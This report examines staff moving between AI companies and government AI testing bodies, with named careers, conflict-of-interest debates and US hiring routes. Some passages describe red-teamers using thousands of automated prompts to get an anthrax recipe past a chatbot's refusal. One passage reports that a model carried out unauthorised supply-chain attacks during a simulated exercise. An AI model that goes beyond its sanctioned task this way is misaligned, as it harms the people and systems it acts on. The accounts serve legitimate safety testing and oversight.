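# Moving technical staff between AI companies and government AI evaluation and policy jobs

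## The jobs, and why governments hire for them from AI companies

Several governments run evaluation bodies, units that test AI models for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from 2025 until autumn 2026. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. These bodies hire many of their engineers, researchers and product managers from the companies that build the models, or from firms that sell those companies training data and computing power. Many of these people later return to industry.

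"Revolving door" is the common name for the movement of people, in either direction, between a government body and the industry it oversees or buys from. The term is usually an accusation. For AI testing, governments deliberately hire from AI companies, because most people who know how to train or attack a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) learned it at a company. Whether governments benefit from this depends a good deal on what the jobs involve.

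### Testing a model before its release

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes a testing procedure that starts before the evaluators have the model. The company may be close to release, so the staff design the experiments, fix the scoring rules and outline the report in advance, and research directors and outside advisers check the plan. The company then gives AISI access. AISI asks for the version that the public will get and also for a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its testers also want to switch off the safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They want this access because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the knowledge, and a patient attacker may get past the refusal.

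Staff start with the cheapest tests. In some, they give the model large sets of open-ended questions, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric, in which a subject expert has listed what a correct answer must contain. Human experts also grade a sample so that staff can calibrate the automatic grader. Other tests give the model tools and a task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer (a "capture the flag" exercise). This first round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.

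If the results show a worrying jump over earlier models, people take over. They try prompts and attacks made for that model and bring in specialists for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. This takes another week or two. The largest jumps call for several weeks of work and sometimes a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI called these tiers a work in progress.

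The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a day of red-team work at the institute. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

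A more recent test measured conduct instead of knowledge. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test, run before the OpenAI model's public release, in which testers told it only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Language models simulated the entire scenario, so no action reached a real system. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

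An evaluation ends in a report, and whoever writes it must judge how strong a conclusion the results support and which caveats to attach. In July 2026 the American and British bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, an already public model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. From these results, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access. It adds that the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

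### How policy work differs

An official in a White House office or a ministry uses such reports to decide who should test models, what access to ask of companies, and what should follow from a bad result. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is a product of that kind of work. It directs the head of the National Security Agency to set a classified benchmark for cyber abilities and decide which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before trusted partners receive it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

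The difference matters to anyone approving a move because an evaluator with a stake in one company can bias test results for that company or a rival, while a policy official with the same stake can bias a rule that binds or exempts the whole industry. The official's work also leaves no test data for others to check.

Evaluation and policy jobs overlap at senior levels. In September 2026 the UK government made Jade Leung, until then chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The US administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

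### The American, British and European bodies

CAISSI reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six small teams ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current administration's term for AI):

- Agent Security attacks AI agents, for example by hijacking them through planted instructions, and writes guidance on securing them.
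- Applied Systems measures how AI performs in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks measure what they should.
- Chem/Bio tests chemical and biological abilities, including the design of biological molecules.
- Cyber tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws.
- Frontier Assessment compares US and foreign models, works with companies on tests before release and briefs the rest of government.
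- Partnerships manages the agreements with companies and helps to develop voluntary standards.

None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It has stopped publishing reports on particular models but still issues guidance. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

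The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

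The UK institute is much larger. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). But the institute has no regulatory power either, and The New York Times notes that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

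The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than its counterparts in London and Washington. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers who break the rules. In London and Washington, a company could decline to have its models tested, so evaluators need the companies' goodwill, wherever they worked before.

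### What industry staff already know how to do

People who have built or attacked models at a developer have clearly relevant experience for an evaluation body. Experience at a data-labelling company is also relevant, though less obviously. These companies, such as Scale AI, sell human-made training data, ratings and tests to AI developers. If a developer wants its model to answer medical questions better, the labelling company recruits doctors, writes a guide to what counts as a good answer, has the doctors write and grade answers, and looks for graders who disagree with the rest or have stopped paying attention. It may also build a private set of questions on which the developer can measure progress. Nearly all of these tasks have a counterpart in government testing.

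An AI infrastructure company supplies the chips, cloud computing or software that developers use to train and run models. Its engineers spread large jobs over many machines, restart whatever fails and keep each customer's work isolated from other customers' work.

| Work in industry | Matching task in an evaluation body |
|---|---|
| Writing scoring guides | Writing rubrics for automatic graders |
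| Recruiting and checking expert raters | Calibrating graders against experts; measuring how well humans do the same task |
| Building private test sets | Commissioning tasks whose solutions are not already online |
| Running large computing jobs | Completing thousands of test runs in a short access window |
| Isolating customers' systems | Containing a model while it attempts an attack |
| Training models and building safeguards | Drawing out a model's full abilities; breaking its safeguards |
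| Managing a technical product | Getting several teams' tests finished before a release date |

The computing work is more demanding than an outsider might expect. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved from simple capture-the-flag puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, firewalls and defensive monitoring. The team runs them as virtual machines on its own dedicated servers because the usual lightweight tools could not reproduce a realistic company network. Ghanem suspects that few good ranges exist because the people able to build them are busy defending real systems.

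The fit is imperfect, partly because the work serves different purposes. Scale AI's job advert *Product Manager, Public Sector GenAI Test & Evaluation (T&E)* is for someone to run the systems that measure its AI applications, improve them and "prove the superiority" of their performance. A government tester uses much the same tools to find out how badly a product can fail. The pay differs too. Scale AI offers a base salary of $184,800 to $231,000 for that job in Washington, and grants shares to staff in eligible roles. In AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a 2026 advert for researchers and engineers, most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI asks applicants for hands-on research experience with large language models, and mentions that their colleagues would include people who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

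### Knowledge or loyalty

Those who favour hiring from industry expect it to bring knowledge that governments lack. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may be unable to do the task, or the tester may not know how to get it to. Less skilled testers will therefore tend to judge models safer than they are, and a few weeks of access to a model leave little time to improve. AISI conceded in 2024 that it was a long way from getting models to do everything a determined attacker could. Former developers also have some idea of how companies train their models, which the companies do not disclose, so they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive.

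One argument for hiring technical staff from AI companies is that governments would otherwise have to take the companies' word about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, adds that AI's abilities are growing fast but the capacity to check them is not. Taylor set up the US centre and now runs an AI company.

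Critics expect the same hires to bring loyalties to the companies and hopes of a later job there. A conflict of interest is a private stake or loyalty that could sway an official's judgement, whether or not it does. Shares in a former employer are the clearest example, but friendships and the prospect of returning also count. Regulatory capture is the larger failure, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. If most of a team learned at the same few companies which risks are serious and which delays are reasonable, the team may see things as the companies do without anyone noticing.

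This worry applies more strongly than usual to AI testing. Evaluators test the same few firms that used to employ them and are most likely to hire them next. Much of the work is secret, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a tester stopped too early or softened a conclusion. AISI itself says the legitimacy of outside testing depends on evaluators being independent and free from conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine.

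Defenders can reply that testers who expose serious flaws gain a reputation that employers value, so wanting a later job may encourage them to be rigorous. Critics can answer that governments can find skilled people outside industry. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have no stake in the outcome of a model's evaluation because their contracts restrict outside work. These centres have long records in cybersecurity and AI, but it is less clear whether they have enough people who have worked on a frontier model inside an AI company.

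Both expectations can hold for one person, since the knowledge and the ties come from the same job. The engineer who built a company's safeguards may be the best person to break them, but outsiders may also have the least reason to trust that engineer's favorable verdict on the company. The same engineer could test a competitor's model without a conflict of loyalty, but would gain from the competitor doing badly if they still held shares in their old company.

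## Who has moved, and in which direction

Outsiders mostly have to piece these moves together from staff pages, short biographies and press reports about individuals. The record is fuller for executives and political appointees than for the engineers and researchers who do most of the testing. The two groups need separate treatment because a former executive who now sets policy and a former engineer who now runs tests bring different knowledge and industry ties into government.

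### Scale AI

People have moved in both directions between government and Scale AI, the data-labelling company, and some have left government for Scale AI and then returned.

Jason Liang is the clearest case of a technical employee moving from an AI company into government. According to TechCongress' *Jason Liang*, he worked on computer vision at Scale AI as an engineer and product manager, and founded and led the company's data-collection product. He then became staff product manager for its Public Sector Data Engine and built machine-learning systems with two Pentagon offices. In January 2024, TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, sent him to the office of Representative Don Beyer of Virginia. In the House he worked on funding for AI research infrastructure and on the reporting of AI incidents.

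Jason Liang then joined the US centre around November 2024, judging by his NIST staff page, *Jason Liang (Fed)* (2024), which is dated 21 November 2024. *Jason Liang*, a profile from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists him as a member of technical staff who evaluates AI systems for national security risks.

When he began the fellowship, Liang explained in TechCongress' *Meet the January 2024 Fellows* why he had left industry. At Scale AI he had helped create a model that detected damage in Ukrainian cities so that humanitarian groups could decide where to send aid first. He wanted more technology built with such civic aims, and thought Congress could bring that about through investment and legislation. The fellowship also separated his job at the company from his job testing models by most of a year. His ties to the developers he now evaluates were already indirect, since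 Scale AI sold them data and his last product there served government customers.

Christina Knight moved from government to industry. She worked on AI policy for Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and then became senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute (Stanford Law School, *Christina Q. Knight*). By June 2025 she was leading work on machine-learning safety and evaluations at Scale AI. In a podcast interview, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), she explained how the institute weighed the likelihood of a harm against its size, and why it concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. None of this was secret, but a company that sells model testing can use someone who knows how a government customer thinks about risk.

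Her old and new employers were also partners. In February 2025, Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement between the company and the institute to develop tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale AI run the tests and choose whether to share the results with the institute. The announcement does not mention Knight, and her Stanford biography does not say when she changed employers. Even so, Scale AI was selling data to developers, designing tests with the government and employing a former government adviser, all within a few months.

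Michael Kratsios moved from a political appointment to Scale AI and then back into government. He joined the first Trump administration in 2017 from Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm, served as US chief technology officer, and in July 2020 also became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. At Scale AI he was a managing director in charge of corporate strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Michael Kratsios*. He now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series of hostile profiles by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, reports that Scale AI has won seven Pentagon contracts worth $12.3 million during the second Trump administration, but does not claim that Kratsios was involved in them.

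Ethan Klein's path looks similar in outline, but he was an intern at Scale AI. He was a policy adviser in the White House science office during the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein*, a copy of his financial disclosure, lists the internship as running from April 2021 to January 2025, and he was a graduate student for much of that time. *White House Names Former OSTP Adviser Ethan Klein* (Collins, 2025) reports that he returned as US chief technology officer in December 2025. Listing him beside Liang as a Scale AI employee who went into government would be accurate but quite misleading.

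### Chipmakers and cloud companies

No well-documented case exists of an engineer leaving a chipmaker or cloud provider for an AI evaluation body. The closest parallel is Tech Force, a White House programme led by Kratsios that aims to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years each. The Revolving Door Project lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent out computing power, among the companies that recruits will come from. But those companies employ many kinds of staff, and the programme serves federal agencies in general. It is not known how many recruits have run large computing systems or how many will test AI models.

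The gap may be due more to incomplete records than to a lack of hiring. The press seldom covers infrastructure engineers' job changes, and evaluation bodies do have work for them.

### OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

Geoffrey Irving has published the fullest account of why a senior researcher would leave a developer for government. He had led a research team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind that worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He accepted a post as research director at the UK institute in December 2023, started in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

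Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI* (October 2024) gives two main reasons. The first was that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing technical approach still had theoretical or experimental problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of them for years. He thought good solutions would come with enough time, but market forces kept pushing companies to put speed before caution. The second reason was that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, provided that someone made the risks and uncertainties public.

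His other reason was that he expected to make more difference at the institute. He wrote that all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He also admits to some relief, because safety research inside a company makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He believed the benefits often outweighed the risk, but living with that trade-off from day to day made him uneasy.

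The institute's existing staff were already handling evaluations, so Irving spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. He also advised on evaluations and joined the British delegation to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The institute published the essay on its own website, and the essay ends by inviting technical readers to apply, so it is partly recruitment material. It does not mention pay. Irving left industry partly because he distrusted the pressures there, which complicates the expectation that people from AI companies bring the companies' outlook with them. A critic might point to his remark that most employees and leaders at AI companies mean well. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the institute his favourite job to date and announced that he would leave it, for family reasons, to start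 a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Jade Leung came to the UK institute from OpenAI in 2023 as chief technology officer. Despite the technical title, she had been OpenAI's governance lead (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, dividing her time between Downing Street and the institute, where she was helping to run the tests of OpenAI's models.

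In the United States, Paul Christiano is the best-known technical hire. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that went on to start a project to test frontier models independently. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024).

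In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. He kept his government post as senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote in the foundation's announcement, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also means giving up a large part of his work at CAISI, which was evaluating frontier models.

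Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives a motive close to Irving's. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it chose to. He said his move neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge all developers by results they can verify. Irving left a company and Christiano moved back towards one because of much the same worry, so the direction of a move is a poor guide to a person's loyalties.

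Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 after a year in which she oversaw its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. She is a lawyer who had worked in financial technology and on White House economic policy, so she brought Anthropic government experience rather than technical testing skills. In 2026, Collin Burns lasted four days as head of the US centre before the administration pushed him out over his links to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

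Arranged by direction, the eight careers look like this:

| Direction | Person | Path | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | Jason Liang | Scale AI; House fellowship, January 2024; US centre, by November 2024 | Technical |
| In | Geoffrey Irving | DeepMind; UK institute, April 2024; nonprofit, announced 2026 | Technical |
| In | Jade Leung | OpenAI; UK institute, 2023 | Governance, then technical leadership |
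| Out | Christina Knight | US institute; Scale AI, by June 2025 | Policy, then technical |
| Out | Elizabeth Kelly | US institute, 2024 to February 2025; Anthropic | Executive |
| Round trip | Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017–2021; US institute, April 2024; OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 | Technical, then board member |
| Round trip | Michael Kratsios | White House and Pentagon, from 2017; Scale AI; White House | Political appointee and executive |
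| Round trip | Ethan Klein | White House; Scale AI intern, 2021–2025; White House, December 2025 | Political appointee |

None of the technical people in the table has gone from a company's staff to an evaluation body and back to a company's staff, the move that most worries critics of the revolving door. Christiano comes closest. But the people listed are mostly prominent, and an engineer who spent 18 months testing models and then quietly returned to a developer would probably not appear in any of these sources.

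### The count of former Biden officials

The largest published count is of senior officials. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) found more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI-related companies by 10 August 2026, up from 98 in its first version a week earlier. The project's researchers searched for people who had served in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

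The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI employed 22 of these people, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three. Those four companies account for fewer than half of the total. The rest depends more heavily on what the group counts as an AI company. Its broad definition includes chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and investment firms with prominent stakes in AI start-ups, and the total counts a former official at such an investment firm the same as one at OpenAI.

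The method cannot show whether AI companies hire former officials unusually often, because the researchers looked for people who had already joined the industry. They don't say how many senior Biden officials there were or how many went to banks, law firms or universities, and they don't compare the number who joined the AI industry with figures for earlier administrations. Any industry growing this fast would hire many people from all kinds of jobs. The group concedes that some officials may have left only because the Trump administration forced them out, but says they could have found jobs outside AI.

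The count also deliberately covers only one party, because the group wants to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, especially in AI policy and procurement. The group profiles Trump officials but gives no comparable total for them, although people leave that administration for AI companies too. Dean Ball, the main drafter of President Trump's AI Action Plan, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to another profile in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, would join as a senior counsellor on national security.

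Few of the people the group names are technical. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Two others went to OpenAI from the Commerce Department office that funded chip manufacturing. Companies can use such former officials to win contracts and influence rules. The tracker is good evidence that AI companies recruit a fair number of them, but it is little evidence of whether people who test models go easy on a future employer.

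### What no one has counted

No one has published how many technical staff have moved between AI companies and evaluation bodies, in either direction. There are also no public figures for what share of an evaluation body's testers came from industry, how long they stayed, or how many went back. A useful comparison would be how many testers hired from universities later left for a company, since developers may recruit good testers whatever their background.

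An outsider would struggle to compile these figures. Liang's NIST page does not list an earlier employer, and neither does NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), which gives little beyond a research scientist's title and team at the centre. Liang's years at Scale AI are public because two fellowship programmes published his biography. A count based on such sources would over-represent senior people and those happy to publicise their move. Irving and Leung are both senior figures at the UK institute, so their careers are a poor guide to where the rest of its technical staff came from. The evaluation bodies hold the personnel records and could publish totals without naming anyone.

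## Choosing a route into government

Jason Liang came to the US centre through a congressional fellowship. Engineers can also apply directly for a job there, and the federal government has several other ways to bring in outsiders temporarily. The route determines whether a company employee has to resign, who pays them, how long they can stay and whether they may do ordinary model-testing work.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, compared most of the American routes in a November 2025 report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*. The report is about bringing in experts during an emergency, so it treats a wait of several months as a failure, but someone planning an ordinary career move may not mind the wait.

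| Route | Who can use it | Who pays | Longest stay | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire at the US centre | People with experience of evaluating AI and published research | Government | Four years | Shorter than normal, as nobody ranks the applicants |
| Schedule A | Almost anyone; one category is only for university faculty | Government | From 60 days a year to four years, by category | Weeks or months |
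| Expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | Government, or the outside employer if the expert works unpaid | Two years if more than half-time; no limit for occasional work | Possibly short, but the agency must first review the role |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Government, the home institution or both | Four years | Three to six months, sometimes a year |

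LawAI found that even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. Its 2026 article *US Tech Force* reports that ordinary competitive hiring takes about 100 days. The two figures may cover different steps, but these routes don't obviously save much time.

### Jobs that mean leaving the company

Direct hire suits someone who is ready to resign and test models full-time. When there is a severe shortage of candidates, an agency may use it to hire without scoring and ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. NIST used direct hire in 2026 to look for a research scientist for the centre's Applied Systems team, before the centre stopped hiring.

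NIST required at least a year of specialised experience, which it defined as an advanced understanding of generative AI, practice in evaluating AI systems and a record of good peer-reviewed research. Applicants could not substitute a degree for this experience. Applicants for the senior grade also had to have designed and led evaluation research. These requirements favour researchers over product managers. An engineer who spent years building private test sets at a data-labelling company, but never published, might well not have qualified for this post.

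The job offered limited security. NIST could extend the appointment up to four years without a new competition, but it could also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the employee received written certification that keeping them on served the public interest. New staff have to pass a drug test. They also have to file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Applicants had to certify that they had not used AI to answer the application's four narrative questions.

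Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, decides which kinds of job qualify and can add new ones without going to Congress. Four existing categories could cover AI specialists:

- For a critical hiring need, an agency may appoint someone to almost any work for 30 days and renew the appointment once.
- Scientific and technical experts may come in for temporary, occasional consultation. They can continue indefinitely if they work less than half-time.
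- University faculty may do scientific or analytical work for up to 130 working days a year.
- Fellows and people on industry exchanges may stay for up to four years.

Sixty days would be enough to help test one model, since the UK institute's testing rounds take between a few days and several weeks. A company engineer who wants to learn the work and see several models through testing would be better off in the fellowship category, if an agency has set up a programme. In all four categories the government pays the full salary, generally on the standard federal scale.

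### Ways to keep an outside employer

An expert or consultant can come from anywhere and keep a company job. Experts may lead a project but may not supervise federal staff or make final policy decisions. Federal regulations also forbid agencies to use them to do regular employees' work or to cover staff shortages. That is a serious obstacle at an evaluation body, where the regular employees test models. The centre could bring in a virologist to design one unusual test, but probably could not use this route to add a sixth engineer to a cyber team of five.

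Experts may waive their government pay and keep their company salary. The agency gets a specialist for almost nothing, but an AI developer may be paying someone who works inside government. Agencies have used this arrangement sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in the 2021 fiscal year, and its inspector general found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

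Some of these people can also become special government employees, a legal status with lighter ethics rules that an agency gives to someone it has already chosen to hire. Before the person starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that they will work no more than 130 of the next 365 days, about half a working year. They may collect a company salary and government pay for the same days. Criminal law still bars them from matters in which they or their outside employer have a financial interest, so an engineer on loan from a developer could not simply start testing that developer's models. The status suits someone who helps with a few evaluations a year better than someone who runs a testing programme.

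The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. It excludes employees of for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so an engineer at Scale AI or Nvidia cannot use it. An engineer who moved from one of these companies to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could probably qualify after 90 days there. LawAI was unsure whether the Act covers employees of OpenAI, which combines nonprofit and for-profit parts.

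Borrowed staff may lead projects but may not supervise federal employees. They face few other limits on their work. An assignment lasts up to two years, can be extended once for up to two more, and ends if the person leaves their home institution. The institution can also recall the employee at any time. Much of the wait comes from negotiating the agreement and, for a new partner, certifying that it is a nonprofit. The government needs to certify each institution only once, so an applicant from a university that already lends staff may start sooner.

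NIST also takes guest researchers, who work alongside its staff while another institution employs and pays them. Each guest's agreement sets the work and the length of the stay.

Congressional fellows work on legislation and oversight and don't test models. TechCongress, which placed Liang, chooses technologists and pays them itself while they advise a member of Congress or a committee, usually for about a year. Fellowships start on fixed dates, so the wait depends on when someone applies. A fellowship can still be a good first step, as it was for Liang, because it teaches an engineer how government works.

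An agency may prefer to contract with the company instead of hiring the person. The ethics rules for federal employees mostly do not apply to a contractor's staff, and an agency with a contract already in place can order more work within weeks. But contractors are not allowed to make the government's decisions, and the agency still needs its own staff who can judge the contractor's work. An agency that relied on contractors because it lacked expertise would struggle to notice a bad evaluation.

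### Waiting for a security clearance

Some AI testing, including the cyber benchmark that Executive Order 14409 requires, involves classified information. LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

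An interim clearance can save months by letting someone start after a first review of their paperwork. Some agencies grant one more readily than others, and some attach so many restrictions that the new hire can do little useful work. Some agencies also tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may overlook use from several years ago. Even people who already hold a clearance can wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

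Citizenship requirements rule out many candidates. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, and non-citizens earned 59% of AI-related doctorates from American institutions in 2022.

LawAI's main remedy is to give people security clearances in advance and let them stay in their ordinary jobs until the government needs them. That would help in an emergency but would do little for an engineer who wants to change careers. Before resigning, they should find out whether the government job needs a clearance and what work they could do on an interim one.

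### The US Tech Force

The largest current program for bringing technologists into the federal government is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched on 15 December 2025. It aims to recruit about 1,000 people a year, most of them early in their careers, for terms of one or two years. By comparison, the Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year. OPM works with several other offices on the program, including Kratsios's science office at the White House. OPM recruits and screens candidates, and each agency then hires its own under Schedule A and pays them from its own budget.

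At the launch, OPM named 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's public-sector arm. Scale AI and eight others joined in June 2026. Neither list includes Anthropic. OPM says the partners provide training, nominate employees for temporary service and help former recruits find jobs in industry.

Company employees can join as managers and lead teams of younger recruits. They take unpaid leave and may keep shares they have earned but do not yet own, an arrangement that Justice Department lawyers approved. This gives mid-career engineering managers a rare chance to try full-time government work without resigning. Their companies can expect many of them to return with experience of how agencies choose and buy technology.

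Hiring has fallen well behind OPM's plan to have the first 1,000 people in place by September 2026. At the end of May, about 200 people had accepted jobs but only about ten had started, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The first manager from industry was due to start at OPM the following week, and at least 15 more were waiting for a suitable agency.

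FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 engineers were at work by 17 November, half the original goal. Kupor, OPM's director, did not say how many were managers on leave. In June an Energy Department official had complained that onboarding took too long. In August Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. Waterman was put on administrative leave for a time because of the post. OPM insists that it will reach its goal.

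It is not clear whether any recruit has gone into AI evaluation. OPM listed the Commerce Department as a participant, but neither OPM's announcements nor FedScoop's reports mention anyone joining the centre or taking a similar job elsewhere. The programme's listed projects are about using AI and modernising government systems. LawAI argued that testing AI models would fit the programme well and might attract stronger candidates, since engineers can rarely do that kind of national security work outside government.

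Most large agencies were to take 30 to 40 recruits each, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Is Building a ‘U.S. Tech Force’ of 1,000+ Early Career Workers*. Even if Commerce took its full share, the centre would be competing with the rest of the department for them. Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that Kupor has since talked of recruiting for particular departments, and a Commerce track could be used to recruit evaluators specifically. For now, an engineer who joins the Tech Force cannot count on being assigned to test frontier models.

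Other short-term schemes are no closer to evaluation work. The Pentagon's "War Force" recruits young people for two years to put AI to use, according to *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026). MeriTalk reports that in 2026 the much smaller Presidential Innovation Fellows programme sent 17 technologists to ten agencies for a year.

### Routes in Britain and the European Union

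The UK's AI Security Institute hires mainly through its own job adverts. One of them, *Expression of Interest*, invites cybersecurity experts and software engineers of any seniority to apply even if no listed job fits them. The institute also accepts people on secondment, meaning they work there temporarily while employed elsewhere. It may be able to take people of any nationality, but everyone must pass a criminal record check and basic vetting before appointment, and some jobs need a higher clearance. A foreign researcher at an American developer may therefore find it easier to test models for the British government than for the American one.

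The EU's AI Office has recruited technical specialists, normally EU citizens, mostly on fixed-term contracts. It can also borrow experts from national governments, which continue to pay their salaries.

### What the jobs pay

Industry pays more than government for similar work, but the gap in advertised salaries is smaller than AI's reputation for high pay might suggest. Scale AI's *Evals Engineer, Applied AI* (2026) offered a base salary of $179,400 to $224,250, plus shares, for building expert rubrics, sets of human-graded answers and automatic graders. It asked for at least two years' experience.

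NIST placed its 2026 vacancy at the US centre in the top two bands of its own pay system. The senior band required a year's experience equivalent to grade GS-14 on the general federal scale, so it is roughly comparable to GS-15, the highest grade, where base pay reached about $163,000 in 2025. Federal staff also get a supplement for working in an expensive area such as Washington, which could lift a senior evaluator's pay into the lower part of Scale AI's range, but they get no shares.

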